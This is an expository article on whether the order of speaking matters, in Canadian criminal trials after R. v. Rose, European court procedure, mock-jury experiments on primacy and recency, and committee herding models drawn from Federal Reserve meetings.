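Justice Binnie, writing for the four dissenters, thought the accused has a constitutional right to answer whatever the Crown puts against him, in argument as well as in evidence. He reasoned that the accused cannot fairly answer a speech the Crown hasn't yet made. Most trials depend on what is inferred from the evidence, so answering the "spin" is often as important as answering the underlying facts. A prosecutor who has heard the defence's speech can change direction, build on whatever it left out and reinterpret evidence, knowing that the defence cannot reply.

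The majority could fairly respond that somebody has to speak last, and that the Crown is in the same position when it speaks first. The dissenters accepted this but thought the disadvantage should fall on the Crown, because the accused has Charter rights to protect and the Crown doesn't. They also found it illogical to require the Crown to prove guilt yet make the accused answer its arguments before hearing them.

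They had little faith in correction by the judge, because the jury would then hear the defence's answer from someone whose job is to be neutral. They argued that in an adversarial system the defence should give that answer itself.

#### What the studies could show

In *Interrogating the prosecution process* (1999), the law professor Dianne Martin accused the majority of picking convenient parts of a dated literature. She also pointed out that the four works don't address Rose's problem, a prosecutor who exploits a late change of emphasis knowing that nobody can reply.

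Her second criticism is more damaging. The dissenters worried that the second speaker would adjust to what the first had said, which cannot happen in an experiment with fixed speeches. Even a perfect experiment of this kind that found no primacy or recency effect would not refute their argument.

The evidence about lawyers' preferences has a similar weakness. If some experienced defence lawyers like to speak first and others like to speak last, the better position probably depends on the case, which is a reason to let the accused choose. The majority thought it could be an improvement to give the accused that choice, or to adopt a 1982 proposal by the Law Reform Commission of Canada that the accused should have the right to speak last even after calling evidence. But they didn't think the Charter required either.

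It is hard to see what purpose section 651 serves. All the evidence is in before anyone makes a closing speech, so the Crown can comment on the defence's witnesses whether it speaks first or last. That weakens the argument from reciprocity made by the rule's defenders, who say that a defence that brings evidence should give the Crown a chance to comment on it. If speaking last is an advantage, the rule also discourages the defence from calling witnesses. Suppose a minor witness would raise a defendant's chance of acquittal from 40 to 43 per cent, but losing the last speech would lower it by five points. The defence lawyer would not call that witness, and the jury would decide with less evidence. If speaking last is no advantage, the rule does no harm, but there is no reason to keep it.

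Canadian judges had also argued from tradition. In a 1995 Nova Scotia case, a trial judge named Melvin struck down the same provision, and the Crown won its appeal. Melvin quoted an earlier Ontario ruling that a finding of unfairness would imply that every Canadian trial with defence evidence had been unfair. That implication would be awkward, but it isn't evidence that the trials were fair. Melvin overstated the case against the provision by describing Canada as an exception in an English-speaking world where the accused generally speaks last, since American prosecutors usually have the last word.

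#### The limited reply

Four of the five majority judges said that if the Crown's closing speech is unfair, the trial judge should normally correct it in the instructions to the jury. In rare cases where that isn't enough, the judge may let the defence reply.

They said a judge could allow the defence to reply if, for example, the Crown had changed its legal theory of guilt so dramatically that the accused couldn't reasonably have been expected to answer it, or had misled the accused about the theory it would argue. The reply may address only what the Crown dealt with improperly, and may not restate the defence's case or introduce new arguments. Justice L'Heureux-Dubé thought section 651 left judges no inherent power to grant a reply, but left open whether they could grant one as a Charter remedy.

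Rose himself wouldn't have qualified for a reply, because the Crown had kept its theory that he strangled his mother and changed only its interpretation of one answer by one witness. The majority thought it would have been preferable for the trial judge to remind the jury how Jaffe had qualified his evidence, but found no miscarriage of justice. The right of reply therefore covers a new theory but not a new use of old evidence, which was the dissenters' main fear.

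#### Since *Rose*

Parliament hasn't taken up either suggestion for reform. The version of section 651 current to 28 April 2026 still gives the Crown the last speech when the defence calls witnesses.

Appeal courts do intervene when a trial judge fails to correct an improper closing speech. In *R. v. Shaw* (2024), the Court of Appeal for Ontario held that the errors requiring a new trial included the failure to instruct the jury about inappropriate comments in the Crown's closing. In *R. v. Weatherston* (2026), a Court of Appeal of Yukon case, the Crown had broken a ruling under section 276 of the Criminal Code, which restricts evidence about a complainant's other sexual activity. The trial judge tried to correct this with an instruction to the jury and further questioning of the accused. The appeal court found these steps inadequate and said the Crown's closing speech and the judge's final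 instructions had made the problem worse. It quashed the conviction and ordered a new trial.

Neither court decided its case on the order of speeches alone or questioned section 651. But the cases show the drawback of relying on judges for correction. A short reply by the defence takes minutes, while a successful appeal means repeating the whole trial with witnesses whose memories have had years to fade.

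### Answering the court's own adviser

Sometimes the last person to address the judges isn't a party. Belgium's highest court, the Court of Cassation, hears a senior law officer's independent opinion on whether an appeal should succeed. The officer used to speak after the parties, who couldn't reply, and then advise the judges during their private deliberations. In 1970 the European Court of Human Rights found nothing wrong with this, because the officer was impartial and had no client.

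The European Court of Human Rights changed course in *Borgers v. Belgium* (1991), a case brought by a lawyer convicted of forgery. The court still accepted that the advocate-general at Belgium's Court of Cassation was independent. But once he recommended dismissing Borgers's appeal, he became Borgers's opponent to an outside observer, and Borgers had no chance to answer him. His presence at the deliberations made this worse, since he could seem to have another chance to press his view in private. The court found a breach of the right to a fair trial by eighteen votes to four.

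*Borgers* was a criminal case and relied heavily on how the procedure looked to the accused. *Vermeulen v. Belgium* (1996), which arose from a bankruptcy, extended the rule to civil cases and gave it a broader basis. Parties must in principle be able to know and comment on any evidence or observations submitted to influence the court's decision, even by an independent officer. The Canadian dissenters defended a similar principle two years later.

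The usual criticism of letting parties reply to the officer's opinion is that this treats an adviser as an adversary. The officer has no stake in the result, and his opinion may be closer to a judge's first draft than to a party's speech. If parties can answer him, it isn't clear why they shouldn't also answer the judge who prepares a draft for colleagues. In *Emesa Sugar* (2000), the Court of Justice of the European Union refused to let a company comment on its Advocate General's opinion because he is a member of the court, though it noted that it could reopen the hearing if necessary.

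*Kress v. France* (2001) settled how much opportunity to reply a party must have. Marlène Kress had sued the public hospitals in Strasbourg over harm she suffered after an operation. At France's highest administrative court, an officer known at the time as the Government Commissioner gave an opinion after the lawyers had spoken. Kress complained that she hadn't seen it in advance and couldn't reply.

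The European Court found the procedure adequate, for these reasons:

- The lawyers could ask the Commissioner before the hearing for the general line he would take.
- After he had spoken, they could send the judges a written note in answer, as Kress's lawyer did.
- If he raised a ground that neither party had argued, the presiding judge would adjourn so that both could respond.

The parties therefore need an effective opportunity to answer, but the answer doesn't have to be oral, and they don't have to see the full text beforehand. However, the court ruled by ten votes to seven that the Commissioner's attendance at the deliberations, where nobody could answer him, was a breach. A 2009 French decree renamed the Commissioner the public rapporteur. It also went further than the ruling on replies required, by letting lawyers make brief oral remarks after he has spoken.

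A written note suits professional judges, who can read it before they decide. As a remedy, it would suit Rose's case much less, because the jury went from the speeches to the judge's instructions and then to its verdict.

### Nothing new in reply

The right to speak last would be dangerous if a party could save its best material for it. Courts therefore limit what a reply may contain, and give the other side another turn if the reply exceeds those limits.

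In a fraud trial that follows the American order, the prosecutor might have two good arguments, a forged signature and a series of unexplained bank deposits. If nothing limited the rebuttal, he could argue only the signature at first, wait for the defence to spend its speech on it, and then raise the deposits when the defence could no longer reply.

Suppose the rebuttal may answer only what the defence has said. If he leaves the deposits out of his first speech and the defence doesn't mention them either, he can't use them at all. If the judge instead lets him raise them late but allows the defence a further reply, called a *surreply* or *surrebuttal*, the defence answers them anyway. Under either rule he gains nothing by waiting. He can still respond to an argument he couldn't have foreseen, which is the best reason for having a rebuttal.

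In Li and Norman's model of experts who choose tests, outcomes depend on the order of the parties' last turns, and a turn is a chance to add anything. A prosecutor whose rebuttal may only answer the defence doesn't have such a turn, so the defence is the last party free to choose its subject, even though the prosecutor speaks last.

The same two devices appear throughout the law:

| Setting | Limit on the last speaker | If new matter gets in |
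|---|---|---|
| Federal closing speeches | Rebuttal answers the defence | Judge may allow a surrebuttal |
| Minnesota closing speeches | Rebuttal must respond directly to the defence | Judge may allow a surrebuttal to misstatements or prejudicial remarks |
| Canadian reply after *Rose* | Only points the Crown dealt with improperly | – |
| French administrative court | – | Adjournment so that the parties can respond |
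| American written motions | No new grounds in the reply | Court disregards them or allows a surreply |

Minnesota has changed its order of argument more than any other state. It used to be the only one where the defendant argued last in every case. It now gives the prosecution a rebuttal and, to compensate, provides for a surrebuttal in its rules. In most places, a surrebuttal depends on the judge's general powers. In federal courts, Rule 29.1 requires the prosecution to go first but otherwise leaves the judge free to keep the arguments fair and orderly, as the Second Circuit explained in *United States v. Cardascia* (1991), quoted in Alexi's *In what circumstances will a defense offer an opportunity to respond*. The ruling cites a 1979 case in which the trial judge offered the defendants a surrebuttal after a last-minute surprise.

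A similar rule applies to witnesses. In *R. v. Krause* (1986), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the Crown may not split its case. It must present its relevant evidence before the defence begins, and may call more afterwards only to answer something new that it couldn't reasonably have anticipated. Otherwise the Crown could hold back evidence until a defendant had committed himself to an account of events, then use it to contradict him.

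In appeals, where most argument is in writing, the appellant files the first brief and may answer the other side's brief with a reply. The appellant goes last because he has to show that the lower court was wrong. American federal appeals courts generally refuse to consider an argument that appears for the first time in the reply. For motions in the trial courts, under *Beaird v. Seagate Technology* (1998), a judge must either ignore new material in a reply or let the other side respond to it.

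Ignoring a late point protects fairness and saves time, but it can make the decision less accurate because the point may be right. Allowing a surreply preserves accuracy but takes longer, and the other side may then ask for yet another reply. The exchange should still end quickly if the judge enforces the rule that each reply may address only what was new in the previous one, because each reply then has less to cover.

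Deciding what counts as new is difficult. Judges can recognise a new document or legal theory fairly easily, but a new inference is harder to identify. A prosecutor might give the bank deposits one sentence in his first speech and ten minutes in the rebuttal, and say that he was only developing a point already made. In *Rose*, the defence had already heard the evidence about the blue face, and the Crown's theory of the killing had not changed. A strict ban on new matter might not have kept the Crown's argument about the face out, even though the defence first heard that argument in a speech it could no longer answer.

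## Experiments on speaking order with mock jurors

The best recent estimate of how far order alone sways a listener comes from Poland. In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) gave summaries of six real criminal cases to 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people with no legal training. Each summary had an incriminating half and an exonerating half, which participants read in one order or the other before rating the suspect's guilt.

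All four groups gave more weight to the half they read last. On a scale from 0 to 1, guilt ratings were higher when the incriminating half came last, by 0.21 among lay readers, 0.14 among judges, 0.12 among prosecutors and 0.08 among attorneys. The professionals' smaller figures are weak evidence that legal training reduces this effect, because chance could explain the differences between groups.

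Wojciechowski, a lawyer himself, recruited the professionals through his own contacts. They read the cases wherever they liked, so nobody could check that they read the halves in order. A supervised repeat with psychology students found the same effect. A remaining problem is that each summary grouped each side's evidence in one block. In a trial where incriminating and exonerating evidence alternate, neither side has as clear a last turn.

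### The "law of primacy" and the effect of delay

In *The Law of Primacy in Persuasion* (1925), the psychologist F. H. Lund had students read an argument for one side of a disputed question and then an argument for the other. Their opinions moved more towards the side they read first, and Lund proposed this primacy effect as a general law. Later research did not support such a law. According to the encyclopedia article *Primacy/Recency Effects*, Carl Hovland's group at Yale reported in 1957 that some studies found primacy, others recency and others neither. *Combined Anchoring* (Imhoff and Nickolaus, 2021) quotes a 1967 review that found only "an assortment of miscellaneous variables" that seemed to favour one or the other.

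In 1968 the lawyer Lawson still thought that primacy effects very probably influence jurors, according to Temple Law's *Brain Lessons* (2022). He worried about American criminal trials in particular, because the prosecution gives both the first opening statement and the last closing speech.

Miller and Campbell (1959) had already shown that timing could explain much of the disagreement. They edited the transcript of a damages case over a defective vaporizer, putting all the plaintiff's material in one block and all the defendant's in another (LibreTexts, *Primacy and Recency Effects*). Participants received the two blocks either back to back or a week apart, and gave their opinion either straight after the second block or a week later.

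Their explanation assumes that people forget quickly at first and then more slowly, and that the first speech leaves a somewhat stronger lasting impression. As an example with invented numbers, suppose each speech takes an hour and its impact has two parts. One part fades, from 60 points when the speech ends to 50 an hour later, 15 after a week and 5 after two weeks. The other part lasts, and is worth 30 points for the first speech and 20 for the second.

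| Gap between speeches | Time of judgment | First speech | Second speech | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | 30 + 50 = 80 | 20 + 60 = 80 | No effect |
| None | A week later | 30 + 15 = 45 | 20 + 15 = 35 | Primacy |
| A week | At once | 30 + 15 = 45 | 20 + 60 = 80 | Recency |
| A week | A week later | 30 + 5 = 35 | 20 + 15 = 35 | No effect |

Miller and Campbell found this pattern, with primacy in the second case, recency in the third and no reliable effect in the other two. Forgetting alone can't produce primacy, because the first speech is always older. Primacy in the second case therefore depends on the first speech's lasting advantage, which is an unexplained assumption of the model.

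In a long trial, the prosecution's witnesses may testify weeks before the defence's, and the jury decides soon after the last witness. This timing is closest to the third row. The closing speeches come back to back, shortly before the verdict, as in the first row. So if the model is right, jurors should show a recency effect for evidence but little or no order effect for closing speeches.

### Changing the order of trial evidence

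In *Order of Presentation at Trial* (1972), Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli varied which side's evidence came first and whether the evidence ran from weak to strong or strong to weak. According to the literature review in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017), they found a significant recency effect in three of the four conditions. In *Witnesses and Their Testimony* (1982), Pennington objected that earlier simulations didn't follow courtroom procedure closely enough. He kept the structure of a criminal trial, varied the order of witnesses and testimony, and found a primacy effect instead.

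Kerstholt and Jackson (1998) found that the effect of order can depend on when jurors judge guilt. Mock jurors who estimated the probability of guilt after every piece of evidence showed a recency effect. Those who judged only at the end showed this effect only if they had received background information.

Costabile and Klein (2005) varied when a critical piece of evidence appeared in a murder trial. Mock jurors convicted more often when they heard it late than early, even if it was inadmissible. Memory seems to have contributed to this difference. *The impact of individual differences on jurors' note taking during trials* reports that just over a fifth of the jurors forgot the defendant's wiretapped confession, and that those who forgot it were less likely to convict. The experiment is better evidence about when a lawyer should present the strongest item than about which side should go last.

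Engel and colleagues tested that second question more directly. Their participants acted as jurors in the case of an employee accused of stealing from a company safe. They saw twelve items of information on a screen and couldn't go back to any of them. Temple Law reports that in the first study, with 221 people, 32 per cent convicted when the incriminating evidence came first and 40 per cent when it was mixed with the rest. Chance could explain that difference, but participants' estimates of the probability of guilt differed more clearly.

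The second study, with 332 people, added a group who saw the exonerating evidence first. Engel and colleagues also asked some participants, halfway through, which verdict they leaned towards. The table shows their answers.

| Order of evidence | Leaned towards conviction halfway | Final estimate of guilt | Convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating, then exonerating | 60% | 53% | 33% |
| Mixed | 27% | 60% | 45% |
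| Exonerating, then incriminating | 12% | 64% | 58% |

The group most inclined to convict at the halfway point was the least likely to convict at the end. The order effect was about the same whether or not participants had stated a leaning. If first impressions tend to last, asking people to state one should have made it last longer.

Engel and colleagues conclude that the defendant should speak last if the aim is to prevent false convictions. Their experiment is good evidence that speaking last helps a defendant, but not that it makes verdicts more accurate. They calculated that the evidence in the first study's version of the case put the probability of guilt above 99.9 per cent, so people who heard the exonerating evidence last ended up further from the calculated answer.

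A shift in belief doesn't always change the verdict. In *Law and order effects* (2022), Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 407 law students a murder case with two sets of evidence, each containing two items. They had preregistered a prediction of primacy, but found recency in the ratings of guilt and no effect of order on conviction rates. Many students' belief in guilt may have shifted without crossing the threshold for conviction.

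### Swapping the closing speeches

Imhoff and Nickolaus came closest to testing the effect of the last word itself. They asked 475 German law students to sentence a man who had killed another man in a bar by hitting him with a bottle. The students read a case file and then both closing speeches, each demanding a particular sentence. Imhoff and Nickolaus preregistered their analysis and varied both the sentences demanded and the order of the speeches. Figures below are in months.

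| Prosecution's demand | Defence's demand | Average sentence, prosecution first | Average sentence, defence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| 153 | 75 | 102.9 | 102.6 |
| 153 | 27 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

The order of the demands did not affect the sentences, though the demands themselves did. When the prosecutor asked for four more years, the average sentence rose by 13 to 15 months, whichever side spoke first. Many psychologists would call each demand an *anchor*, a number that pulls later estimates towards it. This experiment does not support the argument, made by some, that the prosecution gains by setting the first anchor. Sentences varied much more when the two demands were far apart, which suggests that some students followed one side and some the other.

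The students could turn back to the first speech, which may have weakened any order effect. Imhoff and Nickolaus defend this by saying that German judges take notes and have both demands in front of them when they decide. The result fits Miller and Campbell's prediction for speeches with no delay between them. It is less informative about jurors who must decide between guilt and innocence from memory.

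Real verdicts are hard to use for this question because courts rarely randomize the order of the two sides. In *Motivational Drivers for Serial Position Effects*, Plonsky, Chen and colleagues study high-stakes legal decisions, but they examine the order of separate cases rather than the order of the two sides within a case. They suggest that a decision-maker who wants to appear consistent may decide later cases differently from earlier ones.

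### Why the order might matter

People can show recency even if they forget nothing, though forgetting is the simplest explanation for it. In *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992), Hogarth and Einhorn proposed that people adjust their belief a little for each new item, by an amount that depends on their current belief. In a simple version, an incriminating item changes a belief *p* to *p* + *w*(1 − *p*), and an exonerating item changes it to *p* − *wp*, where *w* is the item's strength.

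Suppose *w* is 0.5 for both items and the juror's belief in guilt starts at 0.5. If the incriminating item comes first, the belief rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. In the other order, it falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. The second item moves the belief further because the first has left it more room to move. Under Bayes's rule, two items of equal and opposite strength would return the belief to 0.5 in either order.

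Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025), compared these explanations using a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English solicitor wrongly convicted of murdering her two baby sons. Each side had four pieces of evidence, and the 159 participants were recruited online. Those who gave a judgment after every piece put the probability of guilt at 0.67 on average when the prosecution came last and 0.48 when the defence did. Those who judged each side's evidence as a set showed no significant order effect.

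Both groups read the same evidence in a session of about nine minutes, so forgetting can't easily explain why only one of them showed recency. In a second study, 93 people judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and the second side's as a set. The order effect was no longer significant, which suggests that it comes from processing the later evidence one piece at a time.

The participants also estimated how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent. When they judged step by step, their beliefs roughly followed Bayes's rule, given those estimates. This is hard to reconcile with Hogarth and Einhorn's formula. Bayes's rule gives the same answer whatever order the evidence comes in, if the strength of each item stays the same, so the order may have changed how strong the evidence seemed.

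Engel and colleagues found recency even among people who gave only a final verdict, so the response format can't fully explain the effect. But those participants saw the items one by one and may have kept a running judgment without being asked. In the Polish study, stating a view after the first half made the final rating more extreme in the direction of the second half.

Other explanations predict primacy. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie argued that jurors arrange evidence into a story and then choose the verdict that fits it. A side that supplies the story early could therefore gain an advantage. Wells and colleagues (1985) found that an early opening statement helped the defence, especially if it came before the prosecution's. However, a story doesn't have to come first to persuade jurors. In an experiment that Maegherman and colleagues describe, most mock jurors convicted when the prosecution's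 evidence followed the order of the story, and most acquitted when the defence's evidence did.

Early evidence can also distort how people interpret later evidence. Charman and colleagues (2016) found that DNA evidence or an alibi affected how mock jurors evaluated the next piece of evidence, but the last piece still had more influence on their overall judgment of guilt. The same person can therefore show primacy when evaluating evidence and recency when combining it, and the overall result depends on which is stronger.

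*Timing and Type of Pretrial Publicity Affect Mock-Jurors' Decisions and Predecisional Distortion* reports a primacy effect. Mock jurors read news stories for and against a defendant over ten to twelve days. The latest stories had more influence on which side they thought was ahead while they were reading, but the earlier stories had more influence on how they distorted the information and on their verdicts.

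Engel and colleagues measured distortion by having participants rate each kind of evidence in an everyday setting before the case and again after the verdict. The ratings shifted towards the chosen verdict by about 5 per cent of the scale. The shift was similar in every order, so distortion doesn't explain why the last evidence counted for more.

### What deliberation and closing speeches might change

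Most of these experiments measure only individual opinions, whereas a jury has to agree. Deliberation could reduce an order effect, because one juror may remember evidence that another has forgotten. It could also strengthen the effect, because the majority on a jury's first ballot usually prevails, as Kalven and Zeisel found in *The American Jury* (1966).

For example, suppose twelve jurors each form an opinion independently, with the conviction rates in Engel and colleagues' second study. If the exonerating evidence comes last, each juror has a 33 per cent chance of favouring conviction, and the chance that at least seven do so at the start of deliberation is 6 per cent. If the incriminating evidence comes last, those chances are 58 and 61 per cent. If the first majority always wins, a difference of 25 percentage points in individual conviction rates becomes a difference of 55 points in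 jury conviction rates. Any discussion that changed jurors' minds on the merits would shrink that gap.

Some American states let jurors discuss the evidence before the trial ends, which may strengthen the recency effect. The legal publisher JD Supra reports that in research by Kerr and Jung (2018), evidence presented after such a discussion had relatively more influence on the jury's verdict. Asking individuals for a judgment partway through has a similar effect.

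Closing speeches could work in the opposite direction by reminding jurors of evidence from weeks earlier. In the forgetting example, a speech that fully revived the first side's case would change the strong recency effect in the third row to something like the result in the first row. But a final speech doesn't necessarily cancel an order effect. In Stone (1969), mock jurors read both sides and then heard the same forceful closing speech from the prosecution, whichever side they had read first. The side they had read first still had the advantage.

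### Speeches that cannot answer each other

Nearly all of these experiments use fixed scripts. Like the older studies cited in *R. v. Rose*, they therefore measure how speaking order biases the listener, not the value of being able to answer the other side. Even if jurors favour what they hear first, speaking last could still help a party because it can respond to the arguments already made.

An experiment by Insko (1962) suggests that a side may gain by addressing its opponent's evidence, whether it comes first or last. Mock jurors read a statement from each side, which either presented only that side's case or also dealt with the opposing evidence. The second statement had more influence (recency) when it alone dealt with the opposing evidence. The first had more influence (primacy) when it alone did so, provided that the jurors knew from the start that the case was in dispute.

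To measure the two effects separately, an experimenter could have defence lawyers write closing speeches for the same case and let half of them read the prosecutor's speech first. If the defence always spoke second, the difference in acquittals between the two groups would measure the value of being able to answer. The experimenter could then play the prosecutor's speech and the speeches by defence lawyers who had not read it to new jurors in both orders, to measure the listener's bias on its own. Experiments in which people judge debates written by AI systems are closer to the first measurement, because the debaters can respond to each other.

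## Speaking order in committees and assemblies

Committee members both speak and decide, so an early speech can change what later members say as well as what they believe.

Chairmen of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States, have spoken both first and last. A *New York Times* profile by Roger Lowenstein, quoted by the political science site Good Authority, describes how Alan Greenspan opened the discussion with a long account of the economy and his own recommendation. The other members could speak after him but felt great pressure to agree. Ben Bernanke, who became chairman in 2006, gave his views last. In remarks from that year collected in Wrightson's *FOMC Procedures*, William Poole and Jeffrey Lacker, both presidents of regional Federal Reserve banks, described the change. Poole said that Bernanke revealed his views only towards the end of the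 meeting, and Lacker said that he encouraged members to explain their views on policy before he made a proposal.

Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, calls a committee "autocratically collegial" if its chairman more or less dictates the consensus. Blinder (2007), in *On the Design of Monetary Policy Committees*, describes Greenspan's committee this way and says Greenspan encouraged groupthink, while Bernanke apparently did not. The chairman and the speaking order changed together, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the order.

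Bernanke made an exception in December 2008, when the committee was about to cut its interest rate almost to zero. According to Treasury & Risk's *How Quantitative Easing Came to Be* (2014), he asked his colleagues to let him speak first. Later in the meeting, Richard Fisher of the Dallas Fed counted 11 policymakers who wanted to abandon the interest-rate target. Bernanke said this would cause confusion and called a vote on his own proposal, a target of zero to 0.25 per cent. Only Fisher voted against it, and he later changed his mind. A chairman who usually speaks last can still have a great deal of influence because he chooses what the others vote on.

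### Why members echo earlier speakers

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001), in *Information aggregation in debate*, offer an explanation for this kind of conformity that doesn't depend on fear of the chairman. In their model, committee members care only about looking competent, unlike Krishna and Morgan's advisers, who cared only about the decision. Each member has private information that is right with a known probability, but she can't prove what it is. The members speak in turn, and once the truth comes out, outsiders judge each one by whether she was right. Each member therefore says whatever seems more likely to be true after hearing the earlier speakers.

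Suppose five members predict in turn whether inflation will rise. Both answers are equally likely at first, and each member has a private forecast that is right 70 per cent of the time. If the first two say inflation will rise, the odds of a rise are 49:9, a probability of about 84 per cent. If the third member's own forecast is for no rise, the odds fall only to 7:3, so she still predicts a rise.

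The others know that she would have said this whatever her forecast was, so they learn nothing from her. The fourth and fifth members are in the same position, so they also predict a rise. Economists call this *herding*. If the last three forecasts all pointed the other way, the five together would make it 70 per cent likely that inflation will not rise, but the committee would still unanimously predict a rise.

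If the five members write down their forecasts before the discussion and follow the majority, they are right 83.7 per cent of the time. If they speak in turn, they are right 81.9 per cent of the time, assuming that a member who finds both answers equally likely reports her own forecast.

Changing the speaking order can't help when all members are equally able. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that it may also fail to help when five or more members differ slightly in ability, even if the chair can choose each speaker after hearing the previous one.

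### When the least expert should speak first

An old remedy is to let junior members speak first. The Talmud prescribes this for capital cases in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court. When the US Supreme Court discusses cases, the chief justice customarily speaks first and the others follow in order of seniority, although in the past the justices then voted with the most junior first.

Suppose one committee member's forecasts are right 60 per cent of the time and another's 80 per cent. If the better forecaster speaks first, the other will always agree with her, but if the weaker one speaks first, both report honestly. With only two options and an even starting point, the order doesn't change the decision, because the better forecast outweighs the other. Having the weaker forecaster speak first can help if the committee has more than two options or will receive further evidence.

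With three members and an even starting point, letting the least expert member speak first always leads to the best decision the combined forecasts allow. Ottaviani and Sørensen give an example with four members in which this order fails.

| Member | Chance that the forecast is right | Effect of the forecast on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5/8 (62.5%) | × 1.67 |
| B | 9/14 (64.3%) | × 1.80 |
| C | 25/34 (73.5%) | × 2.78 |
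| D | 5/6 (83.3%) | × 5 |

Suppose A, B and C each have a forecast that inflation will rise, and D has the opposite forecast. Together the four forecasts give odds of 5:3 in favour of a rise. If the members speak from least to most expert, A and B bring the odds to 3:1. C's forecast is too weak to reverse those odds, so C would predict a rise even with the opposite forecast, and the others therefore ignore C's prediction. D then predicts no rise, which changes the odds to 3:5, and the committee makes the wrong choice.

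If D speaks before C, the odds are 3:5 when C's turn comes. That is close enough to even for C to report honestly, and C's forecast brings the odds back to 5:3.

Over all possible forecasts, the committee is right 85.3 per cent of the time when its members speak in the order A, B, D, C. When they speak from least to most expert (strict anti-seniority), it is right 83.3 per cent of the time, the same as D alone. Any order in which D speaks first, including strict seniority, gives the same result because everyone else then agrees with D.

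Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest a modified rule. The chair calls on members from least to most expert, but skips anyone who might only echo the others and calls on her at the end. If the rule skips only one member, the committee makes the best possible decision. With four members and an even starting point, some order always leads to the best possible decision, but the right order depends on how accurate each member is. A chair who knows the members' accuracy only roughly could easily choose the wrong one.

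Making one member better informed can make a committee's decisions worse. For example, if the first speaker becomes more accurate than the second, the second stops reporting honestly and starts agreeing with the first. Ottaviani and Sørensen construct a five-member committee whose decisions get worse when one member becomes better informed, even if the chair then chooses the best new speaking order.

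### When speaking in turn helps

If the two answers are equally likely at first, members who report simultaneously all tell the truth, so no information is lost. Speaking in turn can work better when the committee already favors one answer.

Suppose everyone starts out 70 per cent sure that inflation will rise. One member's forecasts are right 65 per cent of the time and another's 75 per cent. If they report at the same time, the weaker forecaster always reports that inflation will rise, because even a contrary forecast would leave her 56 per cent sure of a rise. The committee therefore relies on the stronger forecaster alone and is right 75 per cent of the time.

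If the stronger forecaster speaks first and predicts no rise, the probability of a rise falls to about 44 per cent. The weaker one can then report honestly, and her forecast determines the decision. If the stronger forecaster predicts a rise, the weaker one just agrees, but her own forecast wouldn't have changed the decision. The committee is now right 78.5 per cent of the time. In this case the more expert member should speak first, because if she doubts there will be a rise, the other can safely express doubt too.

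Speaking in turn has a further advantage when members know how good their own information is. A poorly informed member is tempted to agree with the previous speaker, while a well-informed one is willing to disagree, so disagreement is a sign of good information. The committee would not see this sign if the two members spoke at once.

### Evidence from the Federal Reserve

Transcripts of Federal Reserve meetings suggest that members influence one another. In *Sequential Deliberation in Collective Decision-Making*, López-Moctezuma (2018) used these transcripts to estimate a model in which members speak in turn and weigh their own information and biases against earlier recommendations. In *Deliberation and Policy Outcomes*, Riboni, Ruge-Murcia and Tran (2025) found that members learn from one another during a meeting and influence one another from one meeting to the next.

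Riboni and Ruge-Murcia also studied decisions under each chairman between 1974 and 2008 and found that none could move far from the median member's view. This fits poorly with the idea that Greenspan dictated the outcome with his opening speech, although the same pattern would appear if members had already come round to his view.

In the theory, members conform because outsiders will judge them, so publicity could make herding worse. The Federal Reserve provided a test in 1993, when members learned that the public could eventually read transcripts of their meetings. Laurence Meyer, who later joined the Federal Reserve's board, said colleagues told him that discussions had been more spontaneous before the decision to release transcripts after five years. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) found evidence that the change made members conform more but also prepare better, and the improvement in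 preparation seems to have been the larger effect. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, likewise find that the benefits of members wanting to look competent and unbiased outweigh the harm from conformity. These results are a reason to change the speaking order before trying to make members care less about their reputations.

### Rights of reply in assemblies

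In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, committee members have no stake in the decision itself. If some members do have a stake, a committee that leans strongly towards one option may still learn from a member who favours the other, because she will be willing to speak against the consensus when a neutral member would not. Ottaviani and Sørensen see this idea in the House of Commons, where the Speaker tries to alternate between the sides when calling members to speak.

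Under the Commons' customary rules, a member may normally speak only once on the same question. The main exception is the member who moved a substantive motion (a self-contained proposal), who may speak again in reply and so answer objections raised after the opening speech. The mover of an amendment has no such right. Neither does the minister who opens the second reading debate on a bill, but the government can have a different minister close it.

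The exchange ends with the mover's reply because most other members have already used their only speech and need the leave of the House to speak again. This right of reply gives the last word to the side that wants a change, much as appeal courts give it to the party that wants to overturn a judgment.

The right of reply in the United Nations General Assembly lets a state answer criticism even if it has already spoken or the list of speakers is closed. Rule 73 of the Assembly's rules of procedure allows the president to grant a reply when a speech made after the list has closed makes one desirable. Under the Assembly's 1979 decision 34/401, each delegation may reply no more than twice on an item at any one meeting, for up to ten minutes the first time and five the second. When the Assembly holds two meetings on the same item in one day, delegations should save their replies for the end of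 the day, so that disputes don't delay other speakers.

A dispute between two states can therefore take up at most thirty minutes of a meeting. If the two alternate, the criticised state replies first and uses up its replies first, so its critic has the last word. The limits cap the length of the exchange without favouring the criticised state, which the right of reply is meant to protect.

### When every round is costly

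An assembly can also let the speakers decide when to stop. In *A Conversational War of Attrition*, Meyer-ter-Vehn, Smith and Bognar (2017) study two jurors who take turns proposing a verdict until two proposals in a row agree. Each has private evidence and is worse off with every round of delay. A juror who keeps insisting shows that her evidence is strong, because with weaker evidence she would have given in to save time.

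The jurors may also be biased. With a bias of 0.2 in the model, the hawk loses 1.2 if the jurors acquit a guilty defendant and 0.8 if they convict an innocent one. The dove has the opposite losses. If delay caused no loss, the hawk would convict at any probability of guilt above 40 per cent and the dove only above 60 per cent. They disagree about the right verdict only in that range, but neither knows at first how strong the other's evidence is.

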